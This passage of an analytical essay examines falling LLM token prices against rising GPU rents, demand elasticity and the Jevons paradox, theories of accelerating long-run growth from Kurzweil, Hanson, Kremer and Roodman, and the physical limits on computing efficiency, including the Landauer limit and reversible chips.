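As the previous section described, Du found that list prices fell for economy and mid-range models but showed no clear trend for flagships. An exponential curve fits both flagship and economy prices poorly, explaining only 3% of the variation for flagships and 19% for economy models.

The flagship result is weaker evidence about the frontier price than it seems, because Du sorts the models partly by price. A flagship is a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A successor that costs $4 counts as mid-range, so the average flagship price can't fall below $5 even if the best models become much cheaper. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the start of the mid-range trend.

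Du's data on reasoning models are more informative. In the third quarter of 2024, reasoning models cost 83 times as much per token as other models. Two quarters later they cost half as much as other models, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. The comparison uses very few models, and the ratio rose to 23 in the next quarter. But the cost of running models doesn't change that much in a few months, so Du is probably right that most of the premium was profit margin.

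### Why a spending index is not a price index

Customers use some models more than others, so several companies now publish the average price customers actually pay rather than a simple average of list prices. The best known of these measures is Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which weights each model's price by its usage and is expressed in dollars per million tokens.

The index's name has caused confusion. In June, Fortune (2026) cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The average price of a million tokens had nearly doubled, but total spending also depends on how many tokens people use. The index can also rise or fall without any model's price changing. Silicon Data has itself warned people not to read the index as a price tag, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising,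 AI's pricing power looks fragile*.

Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens, another costs $1, and customers use a million tokens of each in one month. They spend $11, an average of $5.50 per million. The next month they use 1.6 million tokens of the expensive model and 6.4 million of the cheap one. They now spend $22.40, an average of $2.80 per million. The average price has fallen by 49% and total spending has slightly more than doubled, but neither model's price has changed. A price index would hold the mix of models constant and show no change.

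*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. The average price paid per token was roughly flat in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models, even though the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen about 1,000-fold.

In 2026 the average fell sharply.

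| Average price per million tokens | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, broad market | $2.07 (late May 2026) | $0.65 (21 November 2026) | 69% |
| Ramp, US firms' use of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 (late February 2026) | $0.63 (October 2026) | 48% |
| OpenRouter | $0.77 (January 2025) | $0.14 (late September 2026) | 82% |

The Ramp figures come from Phillips, who lists three causes: price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, and more use of cached text. The OpenRouter figures come from *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker, who works for OpenRouter.

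Switching mattered a great deal on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, when they accounted for only 14% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much on average. The average price per token fell by 23.2% in August, but the median fall was only 7.6% among large customers, defined as teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both July and August. The two figures weight customers differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure switching exactly, but it suggests that the typical large customer saved much less than the average implies.

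By contrast, only 3.6% of Ramp's customers used open-weight or Chinese models, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramp's customers mostly moved to cheaper models from the same companies, and frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes the lower average price mainly to price cuts on frontier models themselves.

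Caching can lower the average even if customers use the same models at the same prices. Walker reports that agents now account for most of OpenRouter's traffic, about 131 trillion tokens a week against 18 trillion from human users. The newest models serve 88% of their agent traffic from the cache, compared with 55% for models launched in spring 2025. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate, that increase alone cuts the average price of input by 59%, from 50.5% to 20.8% of the normal rate. Token counts also overstate the growth in useful work, because an agent that rereads the same conversation 20 times adds to the count every time.

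### Cheaper tokens, more expensive chips

Tokens got cheaper in 2026, but the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports that Silicon Data's rental price for Nvidia's H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to almost $3 by August. The price reached $3.10 on 21 November. Rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to $6.94.

Other data show a different pattern across chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures, published by a16z, showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Silicon Data's series also shows rents rising, but by only about 40% for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

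Buyers of new chips have been getting more performance per dollar for years, but renters of an H100 paid over 50% more for the same computation in November than in January. Demand for chips had evidently grown faster than supply.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) argues that this combination deepens the losses of AI companies, which already charge less than their costs. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the two price trends alone. Suppose a provider rents a chip for $2 an hour and uses it to sell 4 million tokens an hour at $1 per million, so its revenue is twice its rent. If the rent rises to $3 and the token price halves, the provider has to sell 12 million tokens an hour to keep that ratio. Caching and smaller models could make that threefold increase possible, but without it the provider's margin shrinks.

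Many providers also don't pay the current rent for chips. Some own theirs, and according to UDN, customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years pay less than the market rate. Their costs will rise only when the contracts run out.

### When a price cut raises the bill

People usually use more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. Whether they also spend more on it depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and the price falls by a factor of F:

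use grows by a factor of F^ε, and spending changes by a factor of F^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price cut | Spending after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | 63% of the old level |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | twice the old level |

A small difference in elasticity therefore decides whether AI companies' revenue grows or shrinks when they cut prices.

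The Jevons paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had grown after James Watt's steam engine made it possible to do the same work with less coal. In AI, tokens correspond to the engine's work, and chips and electricity correspond to the coal. Growth in AI use is therefore an example of the paradox only if total use of chips and electricity rises after each token comes to require less of them. Commentators often apply the term to any surge in AI use, but people using more tokens at a lower price is ordinary demand.

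If sellers pass efficiency gains on in full, spending and computing use change by the same factor, and both rise only when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1. If sellers instead cut prices by reducing their margins, computing use rises even when ε is 0.8, because each token takes as much computation as before. Flat spending therefore doesn't show that demand for chips is flat. Rising chip rental prices suggest that demand is growing, although some of that growth may come from training.

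Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one from daily price differences between providers of the same model. They conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the whole market. When one provider cuts its price, some of its new business comes from rivals and adds nothing to total use, so the market-wide elasticity is probably lower. The long-run elasticity could be much higher, because over the years companies build products that would have been too expensive before, and daily price differences don't measure that.

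Use grew faster in OpenRouter's own data. Between January 2025 and late September 2026, its traffic grew from about half a trillion tokens a week to 164 trillion. At the average prices Walker gives, weekly spending rose from about $385,000 to $23 million, or 60-fold, while use grew 328-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in use by the logarithm of the price fall gives an apparent elasticity of 3.4. But over the same period models improved, agents spread and OpenRouter gained customers, all of which would have increased use even at constant prices.

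UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026) reports OpenRouter figures showing that use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold during 2026. The apparent price elasticity of demand fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 early in the fourth. At 1.2, another tenfold price cut would raise spending by only 58%.

Spending slowed even more among Ramp's customers. According to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*, these customers' spending on tokens rose by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over the next two months, though they kept using more tokens. Firms had set budget limits for employees and sent some requests to cheaper models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices. In October, Ramp found that total AI spending rose by 1.65% while the average token price fell by 21%. If token spending grew about as slowly, token use must have risen by more than a quarter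 in a month, which is consistent with an elasticity of about one.

A few months of slow growth could easily be a pause. UA.News reports that token spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, much more than Ramp's figure for all of October. The averages also depend on very few buyers, since 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend with OpenAI and Anthropic.

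Whether spending picks up again may depend on uses outside programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from a peak in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Ramp expects support teams to choose fast, inexpensive models, so their work could add many tokens but relatively little revenue.

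## Whether one law runs from evolution to technology

Brains, language and computers appeared at shorter and shorter intervals, and several writers have argued that one accelerating process produced them all. If so, its past pace could help predict when the next stage will come and how fast it will be. Writers have looked for such a law in technology, economic output and population.

### Accelerating returns

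Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Both use the methods they have already produced to make better ones, so progress speeds up. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The first tools took tens of thousands of years, and by 2001 a major new technology took a few years.

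He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A constant ten-year doubling time gives about 14,800 years, but he expected the doubling time to shrink.

For computing, he turned the two feedbacks into equations:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × N × V

V is the computing speed a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate of V does too, so V is a double exponential. The equations imply this result, although the exponent in the essay's printed solution grows only with the square of time. Such growth never reaches infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. By "the Singularity"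 he means change too fast for unaided people to follow.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Extending the curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined by 2049. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly forecast that by 2029 AI will do everything a person can.

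### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson saw long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world product, the total output of the human economy, going back to two million BC. He combined an old and a new way of growing, x and y, with this formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

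Both x and y grow exponentially, and a determines how abruptly the faster one takes over. In his preferred fit, the switch from hunting to farming is sharp (a = 2.4), and the switch to industry is very gradual (a = 0.094). He suggests that farming displaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | What grows | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
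|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | World product | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | World product | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | World product | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The figure for brains combines two trends in the fossil record over the past 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled every 50 million. Adding the two rates, 1/50 + (2/3)/70, gives about 1/34, or a doubling about every 34 million years.

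If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this likely within a century, though in the abstract of a later version he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" it. The timing is much less certain than the speed. Two of the dates he estimated for the start of the next mode, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them.

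### More people, more ideas

Neither of these accounts does much to explain why a larger economy should grow faster. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) argues that more people means more potential inventors, and that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. He therefore assumes that technology improves at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, population also grew until food ran short, so its size depended on technology. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

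Kremer's data roughly fit this. Population grew by about 0.0045% a year around 10,000 BC, when there were 4 million people, by 0.33% in 1700, when there were 610 million, and by 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion.

Growth like this is called hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years, and population would become infinite. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted such a curve to two millennia of data and calculated, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

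Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut several regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania, with a few thousand people, lacked even boomerangs and bone needles, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The four regions still inhabited ranked in the same order for technology as for land area, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. This supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but a large continent also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

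Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, generalised the idea and added random shocks:

growth rate = s × y^B + a constant + a random shock

Here y is world product. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model. Without shocks or depreciation, any B above 0 makes output infinite in finite time. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 for 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. In his model, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047. He doesn't believe this will happen, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies.

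In his example of how this instability arises, doubling the economy's labour, capital and skills doubles output. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, so there is four times as much to invest in the next round. Each input then triples, and output grows ninefold.

### What goes on the chart

Lists of milestones can show acceleration where there is none. Suppose important events happen at a steady pace, but the chance that a historian lists one is inversely proportional to its age. The list will contain as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and the gaps between them will shrink towards the present. Kurzweil's examples run from the first cells to the World Wide Web, which was about ten years old when he wrote, and someone writing in 1900 could have ended a similar list with the telephone.

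Measured quantities such as world product avoid this problem, but they don't reach back far enough to include biological evolution. For that period Hanson uses brain size, which he admits isn't directly comparable with output. Without the brain figure, he has only two speed-ups. He assumes that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two speed-ups give a 95% range for the next doubling time of under an hour to about 12 years, a range that allows for no speed-up at all. Adding the brain figure narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks, so much of the apparent precision comes from the number that is hardest to compare with the others.

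Hanson also tried to check his model against archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he cites evidence that stone-tipped spears and settled villages developed earlier and more gradually than archaeologists had thought. He takes this as evidence that the transition to farming was about as smooth as the one to industry. But in his own preferred fit, the transition to farming is much sharper, and the age of a spear is weak evidence of how fast the economy was growing.

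### How good the ancient data are

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data used to argue for hyperbolic growth and found that they give it very little support. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, the exponent B could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration.

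In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. In Kremer's table it grew only about 43-fold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano conceded that this depends on the estimate for AD 1. If that figure is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe.

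He also argued that a model with separate growth modes needs more parameters than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's model, but it doesn't show that the smooth curve is right. Researchers who fit curves to population disagree about where the breaks are. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts them around 27,000 BC and AD 510, and finds no break at the start of farming or the Industrial Revolution. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, and attributes the last change to industry and fossil fuels.

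*A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, calls its fit to the data reasonable but ambiguous. That seems right for the period before 1500. Growth clearly accelerated over the whole span from foraging to industry, but the data are too poor to show whether it did so smoothly or in jumps.

### Growth that didn't happen

The modern data are much better, and they are less kind to all three theories. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the 1960 formula as:

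population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, close to the actual 5.3 billion, but 47 billion for the start of 2023, when there were about 8 billion. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved. Kremer's fuller model, in which people eventually have fewer children as they get richer, allows for this slowdown. But that also breaks the loop in which more ideas lead to more people.

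Hanson's preferred fit implies that world product should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled according to Roodman's figures. In an earlier test using only data up to 1900, the same model estimated almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but forecast 22-fold growth for the 20th century, when actual growth was 37-fold. A version that simply added four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth.

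Roodman tested his model in a post for Open Philanthropy. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data and compared its forecasts with actual output. Output was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and unusually low against them at all four dates since 1990. His smooth curve therefore doesn't fit the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution or the slower growth of recent decades.

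Productivity may not even be growing exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that in many countries and periods, productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but only 1% once it reaches 200.

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the past two centuries of fairly steady growth could be a temporary pause. He also argues that acceleration can continue even when ideas get harder to find, as long as investment in finding them grows fast enough. Using Bloom and colleagues' methods on aggregate US data for 1930–2015, he estimates that each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a given investment to about an eighth. In his example economy, acceleration would stop only if each doubling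 cut the gain to less than about 1/500. But in that economy, extra output leads to more people as well as more machines, and in rich countries it no longer leads to more people.

### Neurons and the 1940s

Kurzweil says that the cost-effectiveness of an evolutionary process rises exponentially. The evolution of mammal brains doesn't show this when measured by energy per neuron. Herculano-Houzel found that a human neuron uses about 5% more glucose than a mouse neuron, so the brain growth in Hanson's table mostly represents more neurons, each using about the same amount of energy.

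A defender of a single law could answer that evolution improved what neurons do together rather than the energy each one uses. That may be true, and data from six living species can't establish what happened over hundreds of millions of years. But nobody has measured how much energy extinct animals needed for a given quality of thought, so there is no measured biological decline to connect to the fall in computing costs.

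In computing, we can check the curve directly. Kurzweil fitted this formula to his machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table compares the halving times it implies with the price declines reported in earlier sections.

| Year | Halving time in the formula | Measured halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 2.8 years | over 100 years (before 1945) |
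| 1960 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years (1955–1965) |
| 1980 | 1.5 years | 3.3 years (1975–1985) |
| 1990 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years (1985–1995) |
| 2010 | 1.1 years | 3.3 years for ordinary processors, 2.1 for GPUs (about 2005–2015) |
| 2024 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years for AI chips (2023–2025) |

The formula implies smoothly accelerating progress throughout, but prices barely fell until about 1944 and then fell unevenly. The pre-war figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nordhaus included the operator's wages and Kurzweil counted only the machine. But in Nordhaus's data, the median machine of 1900–1939 was less than three times as fast as its late 19th-century predecessor, so purchase prices would have had to collapse to match the formula. A doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950 averages several decades of little progress with a few years of very fast progress.

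Kurzweil explains such irregularities by arguing that each technology follows an S-curve, which flattens as the technology nears its limits, and then a new technology takes over. He predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow. New technologies have replaced old ones several times. But if the law allows a lull of any length before the next technology arrives, no one can use it to predict when prices will fall.

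Kurzweil's equations also make the growth rate proportional to spending. Yet Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip research that brought no faster growth in transistor counts. Research effort isn't the same as the spending on computation in Kurzweil's equations, but the two presumably rose together.

### Three mechanisms

The record fits better with three different mechanisms, each of which created the conditions for the next.

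Natural selection spreads an improvement only through descendants, so its pace depends on the length of a generation and on which mutations occur. It can favour a bigger brain whenever that brain leads to more surviving offspring despite needing more food, even if neurons never use less energy.

Language let improvements spread between people who weren't related. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with a virus, which can't pass a useful mutation to other virus particles around the world. He starts his data at 10,000 BC partly because, before language evolved, hominin technologies may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that once people could copy each other's ideas, the pace of technological progress depended on how many of them were in contact.

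Engineers working for a market depend instead on how much buyers will pay and what physics allows. Companies can hire more researchers within a few years, without waiting for the population to grow. Wright's law, which links falling costs to cumulative production, describes this stage fairly well but has no obvious counterpart in the evolution of neurons.

Garfinkel makes a similar distinction between foraging, farming and industrial societies. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital because they kept moving. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. He cites Robert Allen's account of how industry grew out of farming society, in which trade made English wages unusually high, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them. Christiano objected that a long list of causes should produce gradual change unless something makes them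 all shift at once. Allen's account partly answers this, since each change encouraged the next, but Garfinkel admits that such accounts are never fully satisfying.

Growth can still accelerate through separate mechanisms, and a new one could accelerate it further. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause. But if the mechanisms differ, the 246-fold speed-up from hunting to farming is very weak evidence of how much faster an economy with AI would grow. That depends on how much research and production work machines can take over, and on what limits the machines themselves.

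## How much further costs can fall

Physics and economics both limit how far the price of computation can fall. Every operation on today's chips turns some electricity into heat, and someone has to pay for the chips, the buildings and the money invested in them. Today's chips use far more energy than physics requires, but electricity is still a small part of what it costs to run them.

### Koomey's law

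Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. They took most of the performance figures from Nordhaus. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend engineers call Koomey's law. Progress was especially fast when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Among computers released between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient did about 100 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient.

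The trend later slowed. Koomey reanalysed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rate for high-performance computers, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a slightly faster one for AI chips.

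| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum-tube computers | 1946–1958 | 1.35 years | 67% |
| All computers | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 56% |
| All computers, later years only | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 31% |
| High-performance computers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 35% |
| Leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 2 years | 40% |

All these figures are for machines running at full load. They indicate electricity use reasonably well for AI data centres, which are usually busy, but poorly for office computers, which are idle most of the time.

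Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation. Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre built around its newer Vera Rubin chips work out to 0.6 picojoules per 16-bit operation (at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second) and 0.07 per 4-bit operation (at 1.4 × 10²¹). The Rubin figures cover the whole data centre and the H100's covers only the chip, so this comparison understates the 16-bit gain. Even so, much of the recent progress came from using shorter numbers, and 4-bit numbers can't get much shorter.

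### The room left in silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. CMOS is the circuit design that nearly all digital chips use. The calculation covers the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

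They chose a range for the best value that engineers might ever reach for each quantity, assuming 4-bit arithmetic.

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
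| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The figure of 30 switches is based on a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at a time. A real chip also needs control circuits, so the pessimistic figure is 100 times higher. The optimistic figure depends on engineers finding a way to cut wire capacitance tenfold, although it has hardly changed since 2007.

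At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires take 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations of values from the ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. This energy is twice the sum of the midpoints because a high value for either part is enough to make the total large. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction.

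To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, as in long multiplication. On that basis, chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. The factor-of-five uncertainty only widens this to a range of 11 to 21 years.

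Real chips don't save as much from short numbers as this conversion assumes. A Rubin data centre can do only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and its 4-bit rate is about 340 times below the limit. Some of that gap comes from the electricity used for cooling and networking, which the limit leaves out.

The limit also leaves out most of the energy used to move data. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from a computer's main memory and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. AI chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it, for example by serving many users at once. Even so, the energy needed for an answer could stop falling well before arithmetic reaches its limit. On the other hand, the estimate excludes some designs that might do better,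 such as chips that compute inside their memory or send signals as light.

Engineers can still make transistors smaller. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has demonstrated a manufacturing process that stacks transistors vertically. It fits nearly twice as many into the same area as IBM's 2021 process and is up to 70% more energy-efficient. Even a 70% gain over five years is only about 11% a year, so for AI chips to keep improving by 40% a year, most of the gain will have to come from better designs.

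### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, however the computer works. A box containing a single gas molecule shows why. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, we have to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. We can do this by slowly pushing a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle.

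The molecule hits the piston and pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V. Here T is the absolute temperature, V is the volume left to the molecule, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The work needed to halve the volume is:

work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

The molecule's own energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 degrees above absolute zero (27°C), the heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but the error hardly affects their wide ranges.) The brain's 25 watts could power about 9 × 10²¹ such erasures a second.

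For each 16-bit operation, an H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even at the estimated limit of silicon, a 4-bit operation would use about 70,000 times that minimum. Much of this gap exists because bits have to be reliable. Heat can flip a bit by accident, and if an energy barrier E holds the bit in place, the probability of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit stores nothing. Reducing it to one in a billion billion takes a barrier of about 41 kT, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is in the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use for a transistor switch. Each operation also needs many switches and the wires to connect them.

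Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor can store a bit that takes only about five times the Landauer limit to erase. Their device works at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, where the limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would raise total energy use 71-fold, exactly cancelling the advantage, and a real one would raise it further.

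The fivefold figure also comes from a simulation based on measurements of a different process, and one of the three reviewers opposed publication. TechRadar adds that the most efficient bits flip by themselves thousands of times a second, so they hold data for less than a millisecond.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in principle a computer doesn't have to erase anything. Ordinary addition turns 2 + 2 into 4 and discards the inputs, so you can't tell from the answer whether the sum was 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Landauer thought this was impractical because the saved information would soon fill the memory.

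Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how Charles Bennett of IBM found a way in 1973 to return a computer's memory to its starting state without erasing it. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backwards. The method takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed that a machine with slightly more memory could do it much faster.

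Avoiding erasure isn't enough, because an ordinary circuit also wastes the energy it uses to charge its wires. Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V all at once turns ½CV² into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the heat is only about:

heat = CV² × RC / t

R is the wire's resistance, and t must be much longer than RC. Taking twice as long halves the heat per operation, and the circuit can return most of the remaining energy to its power supply. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how heat relates to speed in reversible computers generally.

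At half speed, a reversible chip loses half as much energy per operation and does half as many operations a second, so it uses a quarter of the power. According to FirstPrinciples, two such chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip using half the power. This suits AI because its calculations are easy to divide among many chips.

Correcting errors also uses energy, because fixing a bit that noise has flipped requires erasing the record of the error. For illustration, if one operation in a million goes wrong and each correction erases 100 bits, correction adds a minimum of only a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit to the average operation. That is negligible, but the energy rises in proportion to the error rate, so designers can't lower the voltage so far that errors become common.

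Earley co-founded Vaire Computing to build reversible chips. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Earlier prototypes had shown that reversible logic works, but the company says Ice River was the first to include a power supply that recovers energy. A 30% saving is about what AI chips gain in a year of ordinary progress, so the result matters as a proof of concept.

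Earley told eeNews Europe that the company kept Ice River's logic simple, with little more than adders and circuits that pass bits along, and put most of its effort into the power supply. The second chip is meant to come closer to ordinary chips in power, performance and area. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the chip's target speed as about 1 gigahertz, a little over half the H100's clock speed. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

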